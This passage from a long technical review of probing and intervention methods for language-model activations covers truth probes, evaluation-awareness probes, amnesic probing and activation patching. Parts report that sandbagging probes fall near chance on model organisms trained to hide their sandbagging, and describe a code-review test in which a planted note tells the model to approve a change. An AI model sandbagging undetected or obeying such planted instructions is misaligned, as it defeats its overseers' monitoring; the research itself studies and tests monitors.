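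For their main control, Sahoo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts each activation from the name of the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the predictions from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe's accuracy was about 33.5 per cent, which is chance, and they concluded that format accounts for the entire separation.

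That conclusion goes too far, because the control would almost certainly have given the same result even if the model had a direction for deduction. A regression that includes the benchmark's name removes nearly all the difference between the three groups' average activations. When balanced groups have equal averages, the loss of a logistic regression is lowest with all its weights at zero, so the probe performs at chance. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may remove genuine signal, and they leave a milder version, without the benchmark names, to future work. The original score of 100 per cent still does not support the idea of separate reasoning types, but whether the model has them remains open.

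### Crossing the label with the format

To separate a label from a format, a researcher needs examples in which the two don't match. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built such examples for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers had trained earlier probes for it on benchmark questions as examples of tests and chat messages as examples of ordinary use.

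Devbunova trained one probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in this standard way, using 1,076 evaluation prompts and 1,076 deployment prompts of matched lengths. The evaluation prompts came from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot. Another language model rewrote some of the ShareGPT requests as benchmark questions. For evaluation prompts in a casual format, Devbunova used the first lines of dialogues in MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning. Devbunova trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

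| Prompts | Intended context | Standard probe (%) | Probe trained on all four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| First lines of MuTual dialogues | evaluation | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| ShareGPT requests | deployment | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions | deployment | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe had learned the layout of benchmark prompts and did not respond to formal language. It classified almost none of the ShareGPT requests as evaluation after they were rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark template.

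The second probe looks much better, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes it as having recovered a genuine signal of context. But a probe that recognises ShareGPT's content would do just as well, because all the deployment prompts originated there and none of the evaluation prompts did. The perfect score on MuTual is suspicious too, because the first line of a dialogue contains little to show that it belongs to a test. Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 evaluation prompts from two new sources, the harmful-request benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation.

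### Truth and the word "not"

Research on truth probes has done more to rule out other properties the probe might have picked up, largely because of one simple test, which is to negate the statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for LLaMA 30b. The probe, a small neural network, was trained on true and false statements about several topics and tested on a topic it had not seen. It was 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer. When they negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent.

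Levinstein and Herrmann tried adding the original scientific facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. This raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 per cent. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple statements but not in slightly more general ones.

An accuracy below 50 per cent is a clue to what that feature is. A probe with no relevant information would be right about 50 per cent of the time. A probe unaffected by "not" would misclassify a negated statement whenever it classified the original correctly, so its accuracy would be about 18 per cent. The actual probes scored between these two figures. The feature could plausibly be how well the content words fit together, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" fit equally well in both sentences.

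Marks and Tegmark found that a linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic did carry over to other topics. This left open whether models have one direction for truth or separate directions for different kinds of sentence. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, answered with a model of the activations themselves. They approximate the activation $a$ of a statement on topic $i$ as

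$$a \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p$ is $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction. The vector $t_P$ points towards the true statements when they are affirmative and towards the false ones when they are negated.

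The product $\tau p$ is $+1$ whenever a statement would be true without the "not". "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both have $\tau p = +1$, although only the first is true. Affirmative statements always have $\tau p = \tau$, so training a probe only on them cannot separate the two features, and the probe uses both.

The formula also explains why accuracy can fall below chance. The average difference between true and false statements is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements reads along $t_G + t_P$, up to a constant factor. The gap it finds between true and false negated statements is

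$$2\,(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = 2\,\big(\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2\big)$$

If the two vectors are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe performs at chance. If $t_P$ is longer, the gap is negative and the probe tends to get the order backwards, as in the near-zero AUROC that Poulis and colleagues found.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors by least squares, using activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. Their statements covered six topics, from the locations of cities to the symbols of chemical elements, in affirmative and negated form, and they always held one topic out for testing. Accuracy along $t_G$ was high for both forms, while accuracy along $t_P$ was high for affirmative statements but close to zero for negated ones. $t_G$ also worked on statements with "and" and "or", which were not in the training data. Their full classifier did about as well on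 lies that the model itself produced after preliminary context as on simple statements. They found the same pair of directions in models from the Gemma and LLaMA2 families.

This is good evidence that $t_G$ measures more than how well words fit together. Truth is the product of two features, whether the claim holds without the "not" and whether there is a "not". As with the colours of the discs in Othello, no weighted sum of the two features gives their product. If a linear probe succeeds on an even mixture of affirmative and negated statements, the network must have combined the two features before the probe read the activations.

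Testing the probe on negated statements gives weaker evidence that the property is truth, because the statements are mostly textbook facts, which are both true and widely asserted, and negation does not separate those two properties. To separate them, a researcher would need to test the probe on common misconceptions and obscure facts.

The label can also match the concept poorly. "Not true" covers both false statements and those that are neither true nor false. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* measures, in sixteen open models, how far a probe's boundary moves when statements of the second kind switch labels. The boundary moved most for claims about things that are probably absent from all training data, and less for claims from well-known fiction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose probes with more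 than two classes. Even a perfect probe for falsehood would not be a probe for deception, since Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead without stating anything false.

### Reading the text or the processing

A probe can pick up the right property and still add nothing to what a reader of the text would notice. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and bias. In such experiments, the text often reveals the behaviour, for instance through a system prompt that asks for it or the model's written reasoning. The researchers filtered out this evidence, as is already normal when testing monitors that read only a model's output. The probes' AUROC then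 fell by 8 to 38 points on a scale of 100, depending on the setting.

They also trained model organisms, which are models with a deliberate flaw, to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 on unfiltered text. An AUROC of 0.51 is barely better than guessing. A different probe might still find a trace of sandbagging in those activations, but anyone who relied on the 0.89 to catch a model that doesn't mention its sandbagging would have been badly misled.

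Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, chose a property that the visible text does not settle. A model read an anecdote whose author asked whether they had been in the wrong, together with a hint from the user about the answer. It replied with a single letter and no written reasoning. The researchers also ran each anecdote without the hint and kept only the cases in which the model had given the hinted answer. Let $q^*$ be the hinted answer, $q$ the answer with the hint and $q_c$ the answer without it. The label is

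$$y = 1 \ \text{ if } \ q_c \neq q^* \text{ and } q = q^*, \qquad y = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The monitor had to predict whether the hint had changed the answer. It could not tell from the reply alone, because every reply in the data agreed with the hint. In a second task, the model reviewed a proposed change to some code, and the data it retrieved contained a planted note claiming that a human had already approved the change and instructing the model to accept it. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have rejected the change without the note.

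Each monitor was a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that switched on only after the interaction had ended, rather than a linear probe. The model with these weights then read the stored internal state of the whole interaction and answered yes or no. This avoids the risk of choosing the wrong layer or token. To check that such monitors can read activations, the researchers either added a random vector to one activation or subtracted it. The monitors learned to report which had been done, though the text contained no clue.

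Three controls changed the model's computation while keeping the content of the transcript. One paraphrased the anecdote. Another kept every word but put the whole exchange into a single user message. The third kept the words and the chat format but added a system prompt describing the conversation as a replay. Oldfield and colleagues ran each version through the same model and trained a separate monitor on the resulting activations to predict what had happened in the original run. The table shows the average AUROC over five training runs on the anecdotes.

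| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor, single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

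The original run gave the best predictions for all four models, but not by much. Its largest advantage over the best control was 0.014, for Qwen3-32B. For Gemma-4-12B it was 0.004, with a confidence interval that includes zero. A single number, the model's relative confidence in its two possible answers, predicted almost as well as the trained monitors.

The code task worked only with the two smaller models, since the larger ones accepted or rejected nearly everything. The original run again beat the best control by about 0.01. The confidence measure was almost useless for Qwen3-14B, with an AUROC of 0.56 compared with 0.94 for the monitor. For Gemma-4-12B, it scored slightly higher than the monitor (0.82 against 0.80), although the difference may be due to chance.

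The original run mattered more for anecdotes in which paraphrasing changed whether the hint made a difference, which were about 13 to 17 per cent of the test data. All the methods did worse on these anecdotes, and the AUROC of the confidence measure was up to 0.275 lower than on the others. The monitors on the original run had the highest average for every model, often by a wider margin than before. When a decision is close enough for rewording to change it, the details of the particular run evidently carry some extra information.

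In another experiment with Qwen3-14B, the monitor received only the run without the hint and had to predict whether the hint would change the answer. Access to the original activations also helped in this experiment, so the advantage does not depend on having data from the run with the hint.

These results do not show that the text alone is enough, because all three controls still read activations from the model under study, and the experiment did not include a separate model trained only on the transcripts. The "original" activations came from replaying the recorded text exactly, which worked practically as well as reading them live. A model's weights and input determine its activations, so someone with both can recompute them later. The experiment measures how much a monitor's performance drops when the replay is inexact. In these tasks, it dropped very little when the wording stayed the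 same, and by 0.07 to 0.10 on the anecdotes when the wording changed.

### Tools that describe activations in words

When a tool turns activations into sentences, its answers may also come from its own knowledge, because the tool is itself a language model. A user might ask what currency a model associates with the United States and get the answer "dollar". The tool may have read "dollar" from the activations, or it may have read only "United States" and supplied the currency itself.

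*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two such tools. Patchscopes inserts an activation into another run of a language model, usually without extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. On six sets of factual questions like those in earlier evaluations, LIT answered 64 per cent correctly for Llama-3.1-8B and Patchscopes 38 per cent. The same model, given the original text instead of the activations, also got 64 per cent.

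They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. An ordinary Llama model that saw only the reconstruction matched LIT on most of the question sets. The activations therefore preserved enough of the input text for a tool to answer from that text alone.

A fairer test uses facts that the model under study has learned and the tool has not. Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people. In one version, each person's country and tastes fitted their name, and LIT gave the right country 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3 per cent, and the tools' answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the model had learned. When the names and facts were both pure fantasy, both tools scored zero on every question.

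The zeros might partly be due to the model's activations holding little information about the fantasy facts. On a larger version of the data, with at most ten possible answers to each question, a linear probe was only 18 to 38 per cent accurate. The reverse experiment avoids this problem. Li and colleagues taught the fantasy facts to the tool and not to the model under study. A faithful tool should then have been right only by lucky guesses, but LIT gave the "right" answer to between 12 and 45 per cent of the questions. Some of these could be guesses, since there were so few options, but it is hard to explain 45 per cent by guessing.

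The experiments did not cover Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles or Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. The oracle that named a secret word passed a harder test, because the word never appeared in the text. A good reader might still have worked it out from the hints.

### Controls that separate the rivals

A matched pair consists of two examples that differ in the property of interest and as little else as possible. The difference between their scores is $w \cdot (h_+ - h_-)$, where $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the two activations, so anything that contributes equally to both cancels out. *The Illusion of Intent* applies this idea to probes for malicious requests. The probes' AUROC was 1.0 on ordinary data and fell below 0.10 after the researchers removed the most telling words. A probe that only counted keywords would have an AUROC of about 0.5 once the keywords were gone, so the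 edited prompts must also have differed from the harmless ones in some way that lowered their scores. Pairs of harmless and malicious prompts with the same vocabulary are a cleaner test, and the standard probes struggled with those too. In a small pilot study, training on such pairs helped.

Matching true and false statements controls only for the properties that were matched. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" have the same topic, length and grammar, but Paris is more closely associated with France than with Japan. Adding each statement's negation removes this difference between the true and false sets, because each pair of places then appears in one true and one false sentence.

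Crossing formats means that every format occurs with every label. Sources need to be crossed too, so that each dataset supplies examples of both labels, which Devbunova's design lacked. For reasoning types, Sahoo and colleagues suggest comparing kinds of question within a single benchmark such as LogiQA. Leaving one format out of the training data is also worthwhile. A probe trained on multiple-choice questions and chat messages could then be tested on emails, for example, with both labels.

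A text-only baseline shows how much of a probe's score the wording can explain. Garg's word counts are a weak baseline, and a capable language model that reads the full transcript is a much stronger one. If a text-only baseline does as well as the probe, the probe may still be worth using because it takes less compute to run, but its score is not evidence of hidden information. The comparison is most useful on data where the text does not reveal the answer, such as transcripts from model organisms that contain no mention of the model's flaw.

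Testing a probe on new domains rules out only those alternative explanations that change from one domain to the next. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes for deception on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using twelve facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject separated lies from honest answers in the other two with an AUROC of 1.0. But every lie came from the same role-play prompt, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned the prompt template rather than deception, and suggests training on the role-play prompts and testing on lies from a bluffing game, where the model makes up its own false answer.

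## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even if a probe has passed the tests with negations, matched pairs and crossed formats, and does pick out false statements, the model's answers may not depend on the information that the probe reads. Barez and colleagues describe how work between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain. Inferring from that catalogue what models rely on requires four premises.

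1. A probe can predict the property from the activations at some layer.
2. The network computes or keeps the information because it helps with the task.
3. Later layers read the information from the place where the probe found it.
4. What the later layers read there changes the output.

A good score on held-out data supports only the first premise. Training rewards a network for correct outputs and rarely penalises it for carrying useless information. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, so a feature that layer 3 computed for layer 5 may still be there at layer 20. A probe will find it there even if no later layer reads it. Later layers may also take the same information from another token or in another form.

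### Tense in a task that cannot use it

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode only what their task requires. They trained models to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was the same throughout these pairs, so it could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on an equally large random sample of the full collection. They then probed both sets of models for tense, using sentences in the past and the present.

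In one type of network, the probe was 82.8 per cent accurate when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9 per cent when it had been trained on the random sample. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In the other three types, the gap was no more than 2 percentage points. Memorised words cannot explain the scores, because the verbs in the probe's test sentences did not occur in its training sentences. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular gave similar results.

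Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy in the same type of network fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. Restricting the training data to the past tense still made almost no difference. The scores on untrained ELMo layers suggest that the remaining margin over guessing may not come from training.

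In another experiment, the networks had to decide whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at a random place in half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect its presence with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks encoded less of this irrelevant information, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks carry information they don't need.

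These were small networks trained for one task. In a general language model, tense is useful because it helps to predict some of the text the model trains on, and the same is probably true of most properties that interest researchers. It is harder to tell whether a property affects a particular kind of answer. To find out, researchers have to change the model's activations.

### Removing a direction

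One way to interfere is ablation. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it and lets the model continue from the result:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

Every activation then has a component of zero along $u$, so later layers can get no information from that direction. If the output changes, it depended on something along $u$.

The invented two-number activations from the first section show how this can go wrong. The probe's weights were (1, −1). Ablating that direction moves the two false training statements from (4, 2) and (2, 0) to (3, 3) and (1, 1), and the two true ones from (2, 3) and (0, 1) to (2.5, 2.5) and (0.5, 0.5). The old probe now gives all four the same score. But some information about truth is left, because a new probe that adds the two numbers would score the false statement higher in three of the four pairs of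 one false and one true statement.

Ablating the mean difference, (2, −1), works better. It moves both statements about Paris to (1.6, 3.2) and both about Lima to (0.4, 0.8). The activations still distinguish the cities but no longer contain any information about truth. In real data, true and false statements never coincide this exactly, but their averages still become equal, so a new linear probe can only guess, as in Sahoo and colleagues' control.

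An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe used, and trains another on what remains. It repeats this until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, which can mean removing hundreds of directions.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed each property from the activations just before BERT's output step and measured its prediction accuracy, which was about 94 per cent before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

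| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
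| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes could decode phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not harm the model's predictions. Removing grammatical role ruined the predictions, even though it was harder to decode than the start of a phrase. Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removal across the six properties. Six data points are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to refute the general rule that a model uses whatever a probe can decode.

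In this experiment BERT could see the word it was supposed to predict, which is why it was right so often. When the researchers hid the word, BERT's accuracy was about 57 per cent before they removed any information from its representations. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. So BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to work out a word from its context.

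The pattern of errors is further evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. After the researchers removed the 12-class part-of-speech information, BERT's accuracy in predicting hidden conjunctions fell from 78 to 4 per cent, and determiners such as "the" from 82 to 17, but nouns only from 43 to 34. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". We would expect these errors if BERT lacked information about where function words belong, whereas general damage would probably have lowered its accuracy on nouns sharply too.

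The size of the effects is much less trustworthy. BERT's activations have 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind. For grammatical role, removing random directions did almost as much harm as removing the targeted ones. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction for each class, from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. LEACE provably removes all the information that a linear probe could use. The table gives BERT's accuracy on visible words in per cent, with the result for random directions in brackets.

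| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In this repetition, INLP failed its control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the property did. The newer methods removed between 12 and 45 directions, and removing that many random directions hardly changed accuracy. BERT therefore uses all three properties, but removing grammatical role lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, compared with 87 in the original study. The two precise methods differ by a factor of two on this property, so the drop in accuracy is a poor measure of how heavily a model relies on something. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues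 did not have the data to repeat the tests on phrase boundaries.

The effect of removing information also depends on the layer. Probes could read the part of speech of visible words, sorted into 12 classes, with more than 80 per cent accuracy at every layer, but removing that information mattered most at layer 11 of 12. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method of that name, reports a similar pattern. Removal had only mild effects before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, although probes do best on earlier layers.

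The effects in early layers are weak partly because the network can recover what the researchers removed. When Elazar's group removed parts of speech at one of the first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points. INLP removes only what linear probes can find, and the later layers evidently rebuilt the property from what was left. So even if removing parts of speech at an early layer doesn't hurt BERT's performance, BERT may still need them.

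### Patching, and a network that counts

Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's new activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carries information that matters for recalling where a landmark is.

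A patch can also be limited to one direction. With activations $h_A$ and $h_B$ from the two runs and a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation in run B is

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Everything orthogonal to $v$ stays the same. Ablation tests whether the output depends on the information in a direction, while patching tests whether changing that information is enough to change the output.

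Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probing in a 12-layer network trained to count black shapes in pictures containing one to ten of them. After training, it counted perfectly. The network cuts each picture into square pieces and processes them as tokens. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the others, and the network takes its answer from that token.

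One picture contained shapes A and B, and a second contained only A. The researchers took the activation at A's position in the first picture and patched it into the second. The two pictures looked the same at that position, but patching in the middle layers changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. The reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. The shape tokens therefore carried information about the total, although linear probes could barely read the count from them at that depth. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90 per cent accurate on the same tokens, but patching them no longer had any effect.

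The mismatch in the final layers is the clearest example of leftover information. By then the CLS token already has the information it needs, so the count at the other positions no longer affects the answer. In the middle layers, the shape tokens may have held the count in a form that the linear probes could not read, but more likely they held only part of it. In a picture with three shapes, patching one shape's token raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

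The third mismatch was in the CLS token, where probes could read the count with about 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the token changed the answer only in layers near the end. The network may nevertheless use the count in the token's middle layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still copying information from the shapes into the token at that stage, and information from the unpatched shapes could outweigh the patch.

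Elazar's group wrote that a model cannot use information that a probe fails to decode, and *Probing the Probing Paradigm* likewise suggests that a negative probing result can mean more than a positive one. But as the counting network illustrates, a weak result from a linear probe is poor evidence that a component plays no part in the answer.

### Which parts of a truth probe matter

A model can use a direction without using many of the features that make it up. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model. They gave it factual statements and told it to answer incorrectly, and it replied "True" or "False". Their probe was Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction $t_G$, fitted at layer 20. It separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

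The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, each with a direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$. They first ranked the features by $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe's weights $w$. They then ranked them by the gradient, which measures how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" would change with a tiny change in $f_i$. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though this is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

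They then ablated sets $S$ of features by subtracting their contributions:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i$$

Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign that it had stopped working. A second set of experiments compared sets of 16 features and averaged the results over five runs.

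| What was removed | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1 |
| Features chosen by alignment and strength together | 17.6 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4 |
| Random features | about 0.8 |

The researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, but this cannot fully explain why those features did well, because the features with the largest gradients did worse. The second row of the table limits the paper's conclusion. The features in that row also came from the probe, once the researchers accounted for how strongly each feature was active, and they had almost as much effect as the whole direction. The probe's weights alone are a bad guide to what the model uses, but the whole direction does affect the model's answers.

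Removing the shared features made the model less likely to answer "True", whether or not that answer was correct, and did not restore honesty. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 per cent.

Counting flips also misses changes too small to reverse an answer, and features can counteract one another. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the shared features, the proportion of flipped answers rose to 31 per cent at 96 features, then fell to 10 per cent at 126 because the last features removed had been pushing in the opposite direction. When the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. These results come from one layer of one model on one task.

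### A scholar in the year 1500

A probe's readings can closely follow a model's answers even when removing the probe's direction barely changes those answers. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 20 November, Ghosh (2026) asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models labelled as true 41 to 89 per cent of the falsehoods believed at that time, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without it. Truth probes' readings also moved towards "true".

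Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13 per cent. It should have undone most of the change if the persona changed the answers through those directions. A probe at the position where the model gives its answer correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect.

The simplest explanation is that the persona changes both the probe's reading and the answer, but changes the answer mostly by another route. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism. Ghosh also used only linear probes, so the truth of a statement could still affect the answer through a non-linear representation that the removal left in place. The forum post is a useful early result, covering four model families, and its code is public, so others can check it. It is not strong enough to show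 that models in general answer without using a representation of truth. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing a truth direction did change nearly a fifth of the answers.

### How interventions can mislead

Even a complete and precise removal may have no effect because the network has a backup. McGrath and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found components in large language models that are normally inactive but take over when researchers ablate another component. The output then stays the same even though the model normally uses the ablated component.

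The opposite error can occur when an intervention creates activations that the model never produces by itself. Later layers will do something with such an activation, but their response may have little to do with how the model normally works. Makelov's group built a tiny network to show how this can make a patch look successful. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers and combines them into an output:

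$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ would have an effect but is always zero. Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the $h_1$ and $h_2$ axes, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as in an ordinary run with input 5, even though the patch left $h_3$ unchanged. The difference in $h_1$ between the two runs made $h_2$ nonzero, which never happens in an ordinary run.

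The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the milk to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had traced how the model passes on the order of the two names, and the MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. Patching in all of that MLP's activations from a sentence with the names in the other order strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8 per cent. But patching only a single direction in those activations, found by an automated search, weakened the preference by 46.7 per cent.

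The MLP has 3,072 internal numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the ineffective part of the direction they had found, the patch weakened the preference by only 13.5 per cent. A direction in the running total between layers passed the same check. Patching it weakened the preference by 140.7 per cent, and by 127.5 per cent without the ineffective part. A figure above 100 per cent means that on average the model came to prefer the wrong name.

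Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check also rejects genuine directions. In the tiny network, they remove the ineffective part of the direction for $h_3$, patch along what is left, and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They get 1.8 because they don't rescale the remaining vector to length 1. With rescaling, the patch gives 5, but the same procedure also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because this network's output depends on only one combination of the hidden numbers. The check therefore can't separate the two directions in the toy example, and the objection holds there. The check has more force in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

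Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's final answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, although the model gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov's group had already noted that several components share the work in this task, so a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. The groups disagree about whether to call a fact about the geometry of activations an "illusion". Neither gives a good reason to think that the model normally uses that one direction to track the order of the names, and the failure of the full MLP patch is strong evidence that it doesn't.

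### What positive and null results support

A positive result means that changing the activations along a direction changed the output more than an equally large random change did, while the model otherwise worked normally. This supports the claim that, on inputs like these, the output can depend on something along that direction at that layer. It does not show what that something is, because a feature that correlates with falsehood in the data may lie along the same direction. Removing a property and then restoring it helps identify what the output depends on. After removing grammatical information, Elazar's group added the correct labels back and retrained the output step, which largely restored BERT's accuracy for most properties.

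A claim about how the model normally works needs more evidence. The activations after the intervention should resemble those the model produces on its own, and patching the whole component should have an effect in the same direction as patching the part. To claim a mechanism, researchers must also identify which earlier components write the information and which later ones read it, as others have done for the names in GPT-2.

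If removing information from a model does not change its outputs, the model can produce those outputs without that information, at least in the form and at the place where researchers removed it. The model may still use the property. It may normally rely on the removed information but have a backup that takes over, or it may also hold the property in a non-linear form or at another token. The effects of several features may also cancel out.

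Researchers can make a null result more convincing by checking whether the property reappears in later layers, by removing it at many layers and positions at once, and by measuring small shifts in output probabilities as well as changed answers. They should also try the same method on a property the model is known to use. If removing that property has no effect either, the method is too weak for its null results to mean much.

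## When a readable state counts as a belief, an intention or a disposition

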